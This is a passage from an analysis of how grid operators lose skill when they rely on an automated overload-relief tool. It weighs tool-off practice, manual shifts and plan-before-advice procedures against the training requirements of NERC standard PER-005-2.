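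Practicing without the tool on the live grid carries some risk, because the tool might have caught something the operator misses. A colleague could watch the tool's output and step in if needed, but that takes another person's time. Choosing calm days is safer but leaves out the conditions in which the skill matters most. The easiest time to practice is when the vendor takes the tool down for an update, since operators have to work without it then anyway. Some operators may welcome the chance to work manually. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present.

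#### Solving the problem before seeing the advice

Making operators enter a plan before they see the tool's recommendation could preserve skill as well as expose errors. It answers Bainbridge's complaint about advice, because every overload becomes a chance to practise. Each operator would average four overloads a year, but storms don't come at regular intervals. If overloads came purely at random, about five of the 40 operators would have none in the next six months.

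The difficulty is time, since an operator who takes 12 of the 14 available minutes to make a plan has two left to compare it with the tool's. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A full plan makes more sense for congestion that the tool predicts for the next day, because operators have more time to prepare it. In an emergency, they would have to use the one-minute version, with just the flow and the side of the bottleneck, though it gives less practice than working out the whole redispatch. Operators under pressure may also learn to type in anything that unlocks the advice, so someone should review the entries periodically.

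### What PER-005-2 says about each remedy

None of the three is an express requirement of PER-005-2.

| Remedy | Position under PER-005-2 |
|---|---|
| Simulator sessions with the tool off | R4 requires simulation at some companies but sets no interval and doesn't say whether tools should be on; R1 may require the practice if the company's analysis shows a need |
| Manual shifts | Permitted, but the standard does not mention them |
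| Solving before seeing the advice | Permitted, but the standard does not mention it; a change in procedure may require new verification under R3 |

The case for a duty is strongest for the tool-off sessions. Suppose a company lists "return an overloaded line to within its limit" as a task, and its emergency procedure requires operators to continue by hand if the tool fails. An analysis of that task should include the ability to work without the tool. If planning times in the company's own tests then rise from 12 minutes to 16, it would be hard to call its training program systematic if it did nothing in response, given FERC's finding on continuing training. A company that has never run the test is in a safer legal position, which gives it a bad incentive to avoid testing.

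Manual shifts might count towards R3 for everyday tasks if a supervisor assessed them and recorded how the operator diagnosed a problem and chose a remedy. A log of the shift would probably not be enough, as in the Rochester case.

R3 would not catch faded skill, because a company may have checked an operator only once, before it introduced the tool. R1 no longer supports practice without the tool once a company deletes the overload task from its list.
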